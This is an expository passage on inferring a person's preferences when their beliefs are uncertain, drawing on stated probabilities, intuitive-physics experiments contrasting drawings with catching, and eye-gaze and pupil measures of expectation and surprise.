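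The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants weren't given the payoff details, men were more overconfident than women, which helped to explain the difference in entry, as in the original study. The gap in reported confidence disappeared when participants were given the details. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, though by reanalysing Danz and colleagues' data.

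Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people paid under proper scoring rules gave better reports than people who were not paid. The advantage seems less dependable online. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which theoretically sound payment schemes did not always produce better data than plain questions. On this evidence, the best policy is probably to pay people, tell them truthfully that accuracy gives them the best chance of earning the payment, and show the formulas only to those who ask.

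Paying people for accurate predictions also requires the observer to find out what happened, and a rejected action has no outcome to check. In a video game, the observer can run the rejected action and score the prediction, but no one can do this for a career that a student decided against.

### Treating reports as noisy readings of a belief

Taking each report at face value makes the inferred reward only as good as the worst answer. A joint likelihood allows for error by treating the reports as noisy measurements of the same belief that produced the choices:

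log L = Σ log π(a|s; r, T) + Σ log f(z | T, σ).

The first sum runs over the recorded choices, and the second over the reports. The function f is the probability of reporting z when the person's belief is T, and σ is the size of the reporting noise. In the simplest version, each report is the believed probability plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Using one T in both sums assumes that people base their reports on the belief they act on, which is not always true.

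If the reward is unrestricted, the person's choices cannot correct a bad report, because the first sum has the same maximum for every T. The reports alone then determine T, as if the observer had taken them at face value. At the fork, a report of 0.6 would leave the estimate at 0.6. Choices help correct the report once the observer knows something about the reward. If the person also goes Left with log-odds of 0.6 when there is a prize worth 1 at A, those choices point to q = 0.8 and pull the estimate away from the report.

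The observer also needs to estimate σ, which requires asking the same question several times. A single report gives no information about σ, since the likelihood is highest when the report is exactly right and σ is zero. Suppose the answers are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Their average is 0.8 and their standard deviation is about 0.08, so the average has a standard error of about 0.04. Two standard errors either way gives a range of 0.72 to 0.88 for q and about 1.6 to 2.7 for Δ. These ranges are somewhat optimistic, because people remember their earlier answers, and repeated questions may also change what they believe.

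Asking the same question repeatedly cannot reveal a constant bias, because someone who believes 0.8 but always reports 0.6 looks perfectly reliable. To detect the bias, the observer can add questions with known answers, such as the urns of Danz and colleagues, or calibration tasks with known rewards.

### How economists use expectations data

Economists have the most experience with this design. In the 1960s Thomas Juster found that people's stated chances of buying a car or an appliance predicted purchases better than yes-or-no intentions did. But by then, according to Manski, economists were teaching that research on decisions should rely on choices alone, and they did not begin to collect such probabilities systematically until about 25 years later.

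Manski starts his case for asking people what they expect by arguing that it is implausible to assume they already know the answer. A teenager trying to work out what college is worth faces the same problem as an economist who studies the question. Economists still disagree after years of working with data, so it is odd to assume that every teenager knows the answer.

Manski also shows how beliefs and preferences get confused in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski combines two possible preferences, selfish and fair, with three possible beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six combinations lead to an offer of exactly half, and in two of those four the proposer is selfish.

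Asking proposers how likely they think acceptance is would show whether they are selfish or fair in most of these cases, but not all. A proposer who thinks an offer of c out of K will be accepted with probability c/(K − c), which reaches 1 when c is half of K, will offer half whether they are selfish or fair. An observer who knew this belief exactly still couldn't infer the preference from the offer. A game with different stakes or some randomness in the proposer's choices could reveal it.

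The method works even when people's expectations are wrong, as long as their reports describe what they think. In one national survey, Americans in the labour force put their chance of being burgled in the next year at about 16%, while only about 4% of a similar sample reported a burglary the year after. An economist who assumed rational expectations would conclude that people who bought expensive locks had an unusually strong dislike of burglary. With the reports, the economist can see that many of them expected to be burgled. Comparing the reports with crime figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from false beliefs and how much from answers that misreport what people believe.

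Economists also ask people about their own future choices, which is a different kind of question. A forecast of one's own choices depends on wants as well as on beliefs about the world, so it is not a direct report of T. van der Klaauw used forecasts of this kind in a study of 817 Americans who had qualified as teachers in the late 1970s. A 1979 survey had asked them what work they would be doing at 30. Van der Klaauw's model computes each person's chances of teaching, working elsewhere or not working at that age. It then assumes that they name option i with probability

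exp(p_i/m) / Σ exp(p_j/m),

where p_i is the computed chance of option i and m measures misreporting. When m is close to zero, people always name the likeliest option. The estimate was 0.33, which is fairly noisy: someone with chances of 60%, 30% and 10% would name the first only about 62% of the time.

Adding forecasts from a single survey question to the choice data shrank the standard errors by an average of 5%. But the method does not separate false beliefs from preferences, because it assumes rational expectations. That assumption also identifies m, since it lets the model compute what each person should have forecast and treat any departure as reporting error. An observer who suspected false beliefs would have to let T differ from the real dynamics and find another source of information about the noise, such as repeated questions. Van der Klaauw suggests relaxing the rational expectations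 assumption in future work.

Gong, Todd Stinebrickner and Ralph Stinebrickner asked 337 students entering Berea College how likely they were to leave without a degree. The students' average answer was 14.7%, but 35.3% eventually left. The researchers wanted to know how well students understood one benefit of enrolling, the chance to learn more about their prospects before deciding whether to stay. In their model, the value of this option depends on the chance of dropping out and on how much students learn about their future earnings before deciding. The students judged how much they would learn fairly accurately but underestimated their chance of dropping out, so they underestimated the option's value by 65% on average.

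In the same model, an observer who assumed that students knew their chances of dropping out would think them much less keen on finishing than they were. If news received during college has standard deviation σ_n, measured in the same units as the value of finishing, the actual 35.3% chance of dropping out implies that finishing looks better than leaving by 0.38σ_n at the start. The 14.7% chance that students expected implies a difference of 1.05σ_n. Students may have expected too much of a degree's earnings or of life at college. The dropout forecasts alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the survey also asked what students expected to earn if they graduated and if they left. The dropout forecasts were not very precise for individuals, and the researchers could reject the hypothesis that they were unrelated to who actually dropped out only at the 10% level.

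False beliefs can also reverse policy advice. Some school districts use assignment rules under which listing a popular school first can waste a family's best chance of a good place, so families rank schools partly by where they expect to get in. Koşar and O'Dea describe a study by Kapor and colleagues, who surveyed families in one American district about those expectations. Given these families' beliefs, switching to a rule that never punishes honest rankings would make them better off overall. A planner who assumed that the families knew their real chances would have concluded that it would make them worse off.

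### Rounding, answers of 50% and too many questions

According to Manski, people usually round probabilities to the nearest 5%, though they are more exact near 0 and 100%. How much this rounding matters depends on the answer. At the fork, a report of 80% could mean anything from 77.5% to 82.5%, which puts Δ between 1.8 and 2.2. A report of 55% could mean anything from 52.5% to 57.5%, which puts Δ between 8 and 24. The observer can treat each report as a range instead of an exact number, which accounts for the rounding but doesn't narrow the second range of Δ.

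An answer of 50% is worse, because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. Such answers may help explain why American teenagers in a 1997 survey put their chance of dying before 20 at 20% on average, when the historical rate was 0.4%. Manski proposes letting people answer with a range, so that someone with no idea can say "0 to 100%", and anyone who still says 50% presumably means it. But the ranges may be too wide to be very useful. If a person at the fork says "40 to 90%", the observer learns only that Δ is at least 1.5 or at most −6. People may also have no more precise answer to give. In a later review, Manski describes research that questions whether people have well-defined probabilities at all.

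The most serious practical objection is the number of questions. An unrestricted belief about the 7×7 grid contains 9,408 numbers, so asking for each one would take 26 hours at ten seconds per question. Allowing only moves to neighbouring cells reduces the count to 588 and the time to a little over an hour and a half. Van der Klaauw calls measuring every relevant expectation daunting and perhaps impossible, because many decisions depend on long sequences of later choices.

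Researchers can ask a few questions and fill in the missing answers with assumptions about the shape of the belief. The Berea survey asked about earnings at only three ages, and Gong assumed that uncertainty changed linearly between them. In Lunar Lander, an observer could show players a craft falling at several speeds and ask which looked right, since game speed was the part of the physics that mattered most. An observer can also skip questions about actions whose possible results the person values equally, because errors about those results do not affect the inferred reward.

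Another way to ask fewer questions is to ask about the reward instead. Ransom, in *Subjective Expectations and Stated Preferences*, describes surveys that state the outcomes, such as three places to live with given incomes and distances from family, and ask people for the percent chance that they would choose each. Because the question states the outcomes, the answer depends much less on the person's dynamics belief. If someone at the fork says there is an 88% chance they would pick A over B with both places guaranteed, the log-odds are 2, which suggests Δ = 2. Their recorded choices then imply q = 0.8. In the grid, this takes 48 comparisons between cells instead of hundreds of questions about moves. The method works only if people would do what they say and the uncertainty in their answers matches the noise in their real choices. Ransom has never seen stated and actual choices diverge, but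 warns that journals may be less likely to publish studies in which they do.

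## When people's predictions and their actions disagree

An observer who infers a reward from reported beliefs assumes that people act on the beliefs they report. Research on everyday physics gives good reason to doubt this. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. More than half made striking mistakes, including many who had taken physics courses. Many thought that an object would follow a curved path with no force acting on it.

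People who make such mistakes on paper may still act correctly. Vicovaro (2023), in *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, describes a study by Krist and colleagues in which children pushed a tennis ball along a raised surface so that it would fly off the edge and land on a target on the floor. The ball's required speed is proportional to D/√H, where D is the horizontal distance from the edge to the target and H is the height of the surface. The children's pushes followed this rule, but the children ignored the height when the researchers asked them to judge the ball's speed instead.

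Suppose an observer takes the judgements at face value and then raises the surface to four times its height. A child aiming at the same target now pushes the ball half as fast. If height made no difference, the ball would travel half as far, so the observer would conclude that the child was now aiming at a nearer spot.

### Catching, releasing and drawing the same fall

Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, compared actions and drawings in the same people. Thirty-five students watched a ball swing from a cord on a computer screen. In the catching task, a picture of a knife showed where the computer would cut the cord, and the students slid a bucket to where they expected the ball to land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and they clicked to cut the cord. They played 240 rounds of each task. Except in a practice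 round, the screen hid the ball's fall, so they learned only whether it had landed in the bucket. Then, on each of four paper diagrams of the pendulum, they drew the path the ball would take. The researchers excluded three students who often seemed to respond at random.

Smith and colleagues compared five models of what the students expected. The "calibrated" model uses Newton's laws. A ball that leaves the cord at position (x₀, y₀) with velocity (u, v) is, t seconds later, at

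x = x₀ + ut, y = y₀ + vt − ½gt².

The model allows for uncertainty about how far behind the screen the pendulum hangs. A more distant ball would seem to fall more slowly on the screen, so the researchers fitted the strength of gravity, g, to the responses. In the other four models, the ball travels in a straight line at an angle that depends on the swing, flies outward along the line of the cord, drops straight down, or continues along its arc for a while and then drops. The last is a version of the impetus theory.

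Every model also includes the errors people make when carrying out each task. Bucket placement errors grow with the length of the fall, and release errors come from clicking too early or too late.

The students' average responses correlated almost perfectly with the calibrated model, at 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing. These correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they appear, because the responses also correlated at 0.969 and 0.989 with perfect play. The students' systematic departures from perfect play are stronger evidence, because they matched the model's departures with correlations of 0.92 and 0.93. The calibrated model also fitted much better than any of the other four models.

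The students' drawings were far less accurate than their actions. Only 7 of the 32 students drew roughly correct paths, and those who acted in line with Newton's laws were no more likely to draw them correctly than the rest.

| Paths the student drew | Calibrated model best fits their actions | Another model best fits their actions |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly correct | 5 | 2 |
| Straight, at an angle | 12 | 0 |
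| Outward along the cord | 1 | 1 |
| Straight down | 1 | 0 |
| No recognised pattern | 5 | 5 |

None of the eight students in the last column drew paths matching the wrong rule that best fitted their actions. The count of eight is uncertain because it includes five students whose actions were best fitted by the impetus model. Without that model, four of the five would move to the calibrated column.

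To compare the tasks more closely, Smith and colleagues extended each drawn path to the height of the bucket and treated the endpoint as an imaginary catch. These correlated at only 0.17, on average, with the same person's real catches, whereas a single real catch correlated at 0.52 with the average of that person's other catches in the same situation. People's drawings of the fall therefore predicted very little about how they would catch the ball.

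Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier version of the experiment with 57 people, which they describe in *Consistent Physics Underlying Ballistic Motion Prediction*. The same researchers ran both versions, and their model of the earlier one had to assume something different, that people underestimated the ball's speed after the picture paused.

Jennings and Davies (2017) ran a more independent test with the coiled tube in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*. Of 24 students who drew the ball's path on paper, 62.5% drew it wrongly. A second group, who saw a real tube and chose among printed paths, did even worse. A third group, who reached for a real ball as it came out, were the most accurate, but they had to wait for the ball to pass a mark before moving, so they may have seen which way it was going. The researchers also scored the groups differently,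 counting any curve as an error on paper and any reach more than an inch off as an error in catching. The study is evidence of a gap between drawing and catching, but it can't show how large the gap is.

### What catching and releasing share

When catching the ball, people know when it will leave the cord and must work out where it will land. Releasing it requires the opposite calculation, from where it should land to when to let go. The calibrated model fits both tasks with the same rule for the ball's flight. This suggests that an observer could learn someone's dynamics belief from their catching and use it to infer where they want the ball to land when they release it.

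The students made different mistakes in the two tasks. They usually placed the bucket too close to the centre of the screen in catching and often overshot it in releasing, and their errors in matched rounds correlated at only 0.35. The model also predicts a low correlation, 0.19, because a late click and a misjudged landing point have different effects. An observer who ignored the timing errors might think the students wanted the ball to land beyond the bucket.

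However, most of the students had roughly correct beliefs in both tasks, and two separate beliefs would also agree if both were correct. If someone showed the same peculiar false belief in both tasks, that would be stronger evidence that they use one belief for both. Fitting the model to a person's catching alone and then predicting their releases would also be a stronger test than fitting both tasks together.

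The agreement is even weaker evidence about whether people's answers reflect the belief behind their actions. The catching and releasing tasks used the same moving pendulum, the same mouse and the same goal, and neither required anyone to describe the fall. The drawing task did, and the drawings did not match what people did in the other two tasks. An observer can therefore reasonably use a belief inferred from catching to predict releasing, but has no similar reason to use one inferred from a drawing to predict either.

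### Whether seeing the motion closes the gap

The students who caught the ball had watched it swing, but the diagrams were still. According to *Tangled Physics*, a leading explanation of the older errors is that the tasks were too artificial. Smith and colleagues tested part of this explanation by having 67 new students draw paths on a computer. Half watched the pendulum swing before it stopped, and half saw only the final picture.

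Seeing the motion changed some drawings but did not generally make them more accurate. When the pendulum stopped at its lowest point, students who had seen only the picture more often drew the ball dropping straight down. Those who had watched it swing realised that it would keep moving sideways, but they were no more likely to draw the correct curve. At the top of the swing, the ball is momentarily still and does fall straight down, but only 6% of those who had seen the motion drew this, compared with 24% of the others. Watching the motion seems to have given students a sense of the ball's speed, sometimes a misleading one, without improving their idea of how it would fall.

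Motion may help more when people only have to recognise the right path. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, showed adults correct and incorrect paths for a ball leaving a curved tube. The adults picked the correct path more often when they saw the ball moving than when they saw still pictures. But recognition can fail too. Vicovaro describes experiments in which people judged impossibly fast falls as natural for heavy balls and impossibly slow falls as natural for light ones. In another experiment, however, people caught falling balls at the right moment whatever their weight.

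### Actions that show the same mistake

Some false beliefs affect both people's predictions and their actions. In a study by McCloskey and colleagues that Vicovaro describes, about half the participants predicted on paper that a ball released by a moving carrier would fall straight down. In a further experiment, people tried to drop a ball on a target as they walked. About half released it directly above the target and missed. A person who walks at 1.4 metres a second and releases the ball from a height of one metre misses by about 60 centimetres. An observer who assumed that these walkers knew how the ball would fall would conclude that they were aiming about 60 centimetres past the target.

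McCloskey and Kohl found a similar result when they asked people to push a puck through a slightly curved, C-shaped path. People could succeed only by sending the puck straight. Jennings and Davies report that 25% showed signs of expecting it to curve. A later study, in which children and adults dropped a ball while moving, also found no gap between action and judgement.

The type of action may also matter. In Neupärtl and colleagues' experiment, students slid pucks by pressing a button. In a later experiment that Vicovaro describes, people in virtual reality propelled real pucks of different masses and followed the Newtonian rule, while people who pressed keys at a monitor followed a simpler one. An observer who infers how someone pushes real objects from their button presses may therefore be wrong.

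### Catching a ball in weightlessness

Astronauts made the mistake in their actions even though they surely knew the right answer. Faint (2001), in *Does the Brain Model Newton's Laws?*, summarises an experiment by Joseph McIntyre, Myrka Zago and colleagues. Astronauts caught a 400-gram ball launched towards them from 1.6 metres above the hand, at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres a second. Gravity speeds the ball up on Earth, but in orbit its speed stays the same, so at the slowest launch it takes about 2.3 seconds to arrive instead of half a second.

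In orbit, the astronauts prepared for the catch too early, as if they still expected gravity to accelerate the ball. Their movements adapted slowly and only partly. McIntyre and colleagues suggest that the cabin's floor, ceiling and overhead lights encouraged them to keep using a model that is valid on Earth. An observer who asked the astronauts about gravity and used their answers to explain the catches would have to conclude that they preferred to tense their arms early.

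Researchers disagree about whether catching a ball requires a model of gravity. Baurès and colleagues argued that people can time a catch by continuously watching the ball. Zago, McIntyre and colleagues, in *Internal models and prediction of visual gravitational motion*, replied that this argument is flawed. The dispute matters for reward inference because someone who only reacts to what they see may have no dynamics belief for the observer to recover. Jennings and Davies give the example of baseball outfielders, who may run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line at a constant speed, without predicting where it will land. The observer could still fit a dynamics belief to such a player, but it might no longer predict the player's actions once the player had to act without seeing the ball. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the fall.

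### Stated beliefs and play in games

The gap between reports and actions also appears outside physics. In a two-player game, the result of a player's choice depends on what the opponent does, so a belief about the opponent plays the same role as a dynamics belief. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games with three options per player, and also asked them what they expected their opponents to do.

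On average, people failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would fail in about two-thirds. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people's stated beliefs reflected deeper strategic thinking than their choices did. For example, a player might choose as if the opponent picked at random, but then predict that the opponent would think carefully about the payoffs.

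Random mistakes in choosing could produce some of these failures. In an earlier version of the paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004) fitted a single statistical model to choices and stated beliefs. The model allowed for noise, but they still rejected the hypothesis that the choices and beliefs were consistent. Later experiments found that people contradict their stated beliefs more often when they are less certain of them, and less often when more money is at stake. So noise and carelessness probably contribute to the gap, even if they do not explain all of it.

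Another possibility is that people wanted something other than their own winnings. A player who also cares about the opponent's payoff may sensibly reject the option that earns the most. An observer who assumes that players want only money would mistake this preference for a gap between the player's beliefs and reports. Comparing reports with actions therefore requires a known reward, just as a calibration task does.

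### Three explanations, three kinds of error

Smith and colleagues think people have two systems for physical reasoning. One simulates the scene and gives precise answers, and the other combines ideas that people can put into words, such as "it is moving right and gravity will pull it down". Zago and Lacquaniti (2005), in *Cognitive, perceptual and action-oriented representations of falling objects*, also suggest that action and perception may use different representations, but they place the boundary differently, and by their definition moving a bucket with a mouse may count as perception.

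If the two systems are separate, asking more questions does not help. Suppose someone at the fork acts on q = 0.8, with log-odds of 1.2, but consistently reports 0.4. To an observer who uses the reported value, that person would seem to prefer B by 6. The joint likelihood would then need one belief for the reports and another for the choices. Unless the observer also assumes some link between these beliefs, the reports provide no information about the belief behind the choices.

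Alternatively, people may have a single belief and describe it badly. Someone who roughly copies a few points from an imagined curve may draw something close to a straight line. If so, the average of many reports would approach the belief people act on, and the joint likelihood would only need to allow for larger reporting errors.

Smith and colleagues consider this less likely because people make similar mistakes when describing motion in words, even if they have not drawn anything first. Their data do not settle the question, since each student drew each diagram only once. For a shared belief to produce a correlation as low as 0.17, about 95% of the variation in the students' drawing errors would have to be noise, by a rough calculation using the standard correction for unreliable measurements. That seems high, but having the same people draw the same diagrams several times would show whether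 the errors are that noisy.

People may also apply the same rule in both tasks but have different information in each. A still picture does not show how fast the pendulum is moving, and a driver answering questions at home cannot see the traffic. As with poor visibility, this would tend to distort the size of the inferred preference but not its direction. Asking people for predictions in the situation itself would fix this. The second pendulum experiment suggests that missing information contributes to the problem with drawings but is not its main cause, because people who were shown the motion still did not draw the correct curves.

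### Questions that come closer to action

In the catching task, people place the bucket where they expect the ball to land, so their actions are also predictions, and these predictions were good. The contrast between predicting and acting is therefore less sharp than it first appears. People may do better when they have to give one exact place and find out whether they were right than when they have to draw a whole path that nobody will score. Smith and colleagues suggest that people choose the rough verbal method for drawings because it takes less effort and seems precise enough. They propose testing this by requiring more precision in the drawing task.

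On this evidence, an observer should show people the scene in motion, let them use their usual controls, hide the outcome, and ask them to mark a single landing point. Choosing between animations is probably the next best format, although people can find wrong animations natural. Drawn paths and verbal explanations are riskier. Giving people plenty of time to answer may not help if they will have to act quickly. Jennings and Davies describe an experiment in which physicists fell back on curved paths when they had to answer as fast as possible, so their considered answers would have been a poor guide to the beliefs they used under time pressure.

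These recommendations are based mostly on studies of falling balls, in which the catching task differed from the drawing task in several ways at once. An observer can test a format directly by adding a known prize to the situation of interest and checking whether the person's choices match the belief they reported.

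## Reading expectations from gaze and surprise

People often look at where a moving object will be before it gets there, and their pupils widen when something unexpected happens. An observer who records these reactions can learn what a person expects while they are acting, without asking them. This avoids relying on what people say, which can differ from what they do. A look ahead of the object shows where the person expects it to be and roughly when, whereas a surprise reaction shows only how improbable the outcome seemed to them.

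### Looking ahead of a bouncing ball

In *Saccades to future ball location reveal memory-based prediction* (Diaz, Cooper and colleagues, 2013), people hit a bouncing ball with a racquet in virtual reality. Before the ball bounced, they looked to where it would be afterwards. When the researchers changed the ball's elasticity, people accurately adjusted these predictions. They couldn't see how elastic the ball was before it bounced, so they must have been using what they had learned from earlier bounces.

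In a similar task, *An examination of active inference in autistic adults using immersive virtual reality* describes how the eyes usually follow the ball at first, then jump ahead to a spot just above where it will bounce and wait there for about 0.18 seconds until the ball catches up. In *Predictive eye movements when hitting a bouncing ball*, Mann, Nakamoto and colleagues found such jumps in about two-thirds of trials with 23 novices. The novices looked several degrees above the bounce point, at a place the ball would not pass through, so an observer can't assume that people look exactly where they expect the ball to be.

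A simple model allows for this with a constant offset. Let g be where the person looks, x(s') the position of the object in next state s', and c the offset. If the person expects s', then

g = x(s') + c + error,

where the error has standard deviation σ. If they think several next states are possible, the probability of a look at g is

p(g|s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) N(g; x(s') + c, σ²),

where the sum runs over next states and N is the bell-shaped density centred on x(s') + c. The observer can estimate c and σ from cases in which the person knows exactly what will happen.

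This model assumes that people look at each place as often as they expect the object to appear there. After turning Left at the fork, someone with q = 0.8 would look towards A 80% of the time. But someone who always looks at the more likely place would look towards A every time, whether q was 0.6 or 0.95, and the observer would learn only that q was above 0.5. People may also look halfway between two places to watch both, which an observer using this model would misread as an expectation that something will appear in the middle.

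### Surprise as a measure of improbability

Information theory defines the surprise of an event as the negative logarithm of its probability. If m is the size of a person's reaction, such as the change in pupil width, the simplest model is

m = α + β[−log T(s'|s,a)] + error,

where α is the reaction to an outcome the person was certain of and β is how strongly they react to surprise. The table gives the surprise, −log T, for the three people whose choices at the fork looked identical, after each has turned Left.

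| Belief q | Preference Δ | Surprise at reaching A | Surprise at reaching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

Only the person who prefers B is more surprised by A than by B, so even a crude measure of surprise could reveal which place someone prefers, as long as they care only about where they end up. To tell the other two people apart, the observer needs to know β. The observer could estimate β from events whose probability the person knows, such as cards drawn from a deck the person has inspected.

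Surprise doesn't show what the person expected instead. If the visitor on the unmarked bus arrives at C, which they had given a probability of 0.2, their surprise is 1.61 whether they had been expecting A or B.

The logarithm is also an assumption. According to *Eye pupil signals information gain*, many experiments have found that pupils widen more for rarer events, but by 2019 no one had tested whether the relationship was logarithmic. If the relationship isn't logarithmic, the observer could still rank outcomes by how likely they seemed to the person but would get the probabilities wrong.

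Both models join the likelihood of the choices in the same way as stated reports:

log L = Σ log π(a|s; r, T) + Σ log p(g|T) + Σ log p(m|T).

As with reports, the choices can correct errors in the eye data only if the observer knows something about the reward.

### Whose surprise the pupil follows

An observer needs to know how improbable an outcome seemed to the person, which may differ from how improbable it was. Harris, Arthur and colleagues (2022), in *Task-evoked pupillary responses track precision-weighted prediction errors and learning rate*, tested which of the two pupil responses follow. They had 44 people hit virtual balls that all looked like tennis balls. Some bounced normally (65% elasticity) and others much higher (85%). The chance of a normal ball shifted among 50%, 67% and 83% without warning.

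People look higher just before the bounce when they expect a higher bounce, so Harris and colleagues inferred each person's expectations from the height of their gaze. They fitted learning models to each person's looks. In the simplest model, a person's belief moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. A model in which that fraction could change with the person's uncertainty fitted far better, with a Bayes factor of about 2,000. They used this model to estimate how wrong each person's prediction was on every trial.

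Pupils widened more when the person's own estimated error was larger (d = 0.49), but did not follow the errors that an ideal learner would have made on the same trials. This supports using pupil width to infer a person's own expectations, and it is more convincing because the errors were estimated separately, from gaze. But the effect was modest, and many people showed no effect or the reverse. If the individual effects followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.49 would put about 31% of people below zero. Pupil width may therefore work well for averages over many people but badly for a particular driver.

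Pupils respond to more than surprise. Harris and colleagues found that pupils widened more when people were revising their beliefs faster (d = 0.61), and *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"* reports that children's pupil responses were related to how much their beliefs changed. Surprise and revision usually occur together, but a person can be surprised without revising a belief. A driver who knows from years of experience that a road jams one morning in five may be surprised by a jam without changing that estimate. Some evidence links pupil widening more to surprise than to revision. In *Modality-general sensitivity of pupil responses to regularity violations*, pupils widened when a regular visual pattern broke down but not significantly when one emerged, although people can learn from both.

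Light, effort and movement also affect pupil size. Harris and colleagues kept the lighting constant, but the time at which people started their swings differed by about 50 milliseconds between the two kinds of ball, and preparing a movement can widen the pupils. They think this difference was too small to explain their results. Leaving out something the person expects can rule out some effects of the outcome itself. *Salient omissions* uses this method with sounds and touches. When an expected sound doesn't come, no new noise could have widened the pupils.

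Researchers often measure infants' surprise by how long the infants look. Perez and Feigenson (2022) cite an experiment in which infants looked longer when five objects and five more seemed to make five than when they made ten. Looking time is harder to convert into a probability, because infants also look longer at some things that are merely new or familiar. *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for a large multi-laboratory study, describes the causes of these preferences as poorly understood. Brain recordings measure prediction errors more directly than pupil measurements do, according to Harris and colleagues, but they are more invasive.

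### When people do not look ahead

Anticipatory looks became famous through research on whether small children understand other people's false beliefs. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked to where a person with a false belief would search for an object. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán et al., 2021) repeated the experiment with 160 children, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the children looked to the correct side, even when they did not need to consider anyone's beliefs. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser et al., 2018) also failed to reproduce the result, first with 48 children and then with 78. In another replication, Kaltefleiter (2022) found that children looked to the correct side more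 often than chance in one false-belief condition and less often than chance in another.

Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) then studied a simpler question in a much larger project, using new animations. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* reports tests of 703 adults and 521 toddlers. In the animations, one character chases another, which runs through a forked tunnel, hides in a box at one of the two exits, and then moves to the other box. The chaser either sees where it ends up or is away during the move. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers record which exit people watch.

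*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full results. We can use the fitted models to calculate what proportion of people's looking at the exits was at the exit beside the hiding place.

| Group | Last practice round | Chaser knows the hiding place | Chaser does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 76% | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 62% | 56% | 66% |

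Adults looked as though they expected an ignorant chaser to go to the wrong box. Toddlers looked more at the exit beside the hidden character when the chaser was ignorant, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They may have been drawn to that exit because something interesting was there, which the researchers call the "pull of the real". But this pull should be about equally strong in both conditions, so it does not explain the difference. The results therefore leave open what the toddlers expected. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude from a decade of such projects that larger samples alone cannot overcome some limitations of infant research methods.

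Adults also often fail to look ahead. In *Gaze Tracking of Pitched Balls in Coupled and Uncoupled Tasks*, ten people watching pitched balls made rapid eye movements in 33.7% of trials, and only 18.8% of those movements ran ahead of the ball. People may have little reason to look ahead, since Arthur, Vine and colleagues (2024), in *The role of prediction and visual tracking strategies during manual interception*, found that people who looked early at the place a ball would come from were no better at hitting it. When a person doesn't look ahead, an observer should therefore treat that as missing data. The observer should first check that the person does look ahead when the observer already knows what they expect, as the practice rounds in the chasing study did.

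### Wanting and expecting

People look at what they want as well as at what they expect. In a record of free choices the two are hard to separate, because people tend to choose actions that they think will lead to what they want. At the fork, suppose that the log-odds of looking towards A after turning Left are

log(q/(1−q)) + ηΔ,

where η measures the pull of the preferred place. Someone with q = 0.8 and no pull has log-odds of 1.39. Someone with q = 0.65, Δ = 4 and η = 0.19 has the same log-odds, 0.62 + 0.77. An observer who ignores the pull would conclude that this second person has q = 0.8 and Δ = 2, and so would halve their preference for A.

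The observer would at least get the direction of the preference right. If someone cares only about places and usually goes Left, they expect Left to lead to the place they prefer, so both terms have the same sign. Pupil size is a riskier measure, because excitement also widens pupils and can outweigh the difference in surprise. The same person is 0.62 less surprised to reach A than B, on the scale of the earlier table. If the pleasure of reaching A widens their pupils as much as one unit of surprise would, A will seem 0.38 more surprising than B. The observer would then infer that q is about 0.41 and that the person prefers B by more than 6.

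An observer can separate wanting from expecting by making the outcomes equally valuable while measuring the belief. For example, the observer could pay a person the same amount at A and B for pressing the button that matches the place as soon as they arrive. The person would have a reason to anticipate where they will arrive but no reason to prefer either place. Surprise can widen the pupils even without a difference in reward. In *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli*, where the outcomes were pictures rather than prizes, pupils were wider after unexpected pictures than after expected ones, from 1.5 to 2.8 seconds after the picture appeared.

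If A and B cannot be made equally attractive, the observer can alternate a prize between them. Suppose the log-odds of looking towards A are 1.8 with the prize at A and 1.0 with the prize at B. If the person has no other preference between the places, the prize's effect cancels in the average, 1.4, which gives q of about 0.8. Both controls change the rewards, so the observer has to assume that the person has the same belief on an ordinary day.

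### Looking along a path that nothing takes

A driver who always goes Left doesn't need to watch what happens on the right, so gaze during ordinary driving reveals little about rejected roads. But people's eyes can also follow events they only imagine. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) showed 30 people 18 clips of two billiard balls, A and B, colliding near a gate. One group judged whether B would have gone through the gate if A had not been there. A second group judged whether A had caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so. A third judged only how close B came to the middle of the gate or how completely it missed.

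Before the collision, 22% of the first group's rapid eye movements landed along the path that B would have taken without A. So did 23% of those in the group judging causes, though no one had asked them to imagine A's absence, and only 6% in the last group. People looked along this path more often when B would have narrowly missed or barely gone in, which is when imagining the path helps most.

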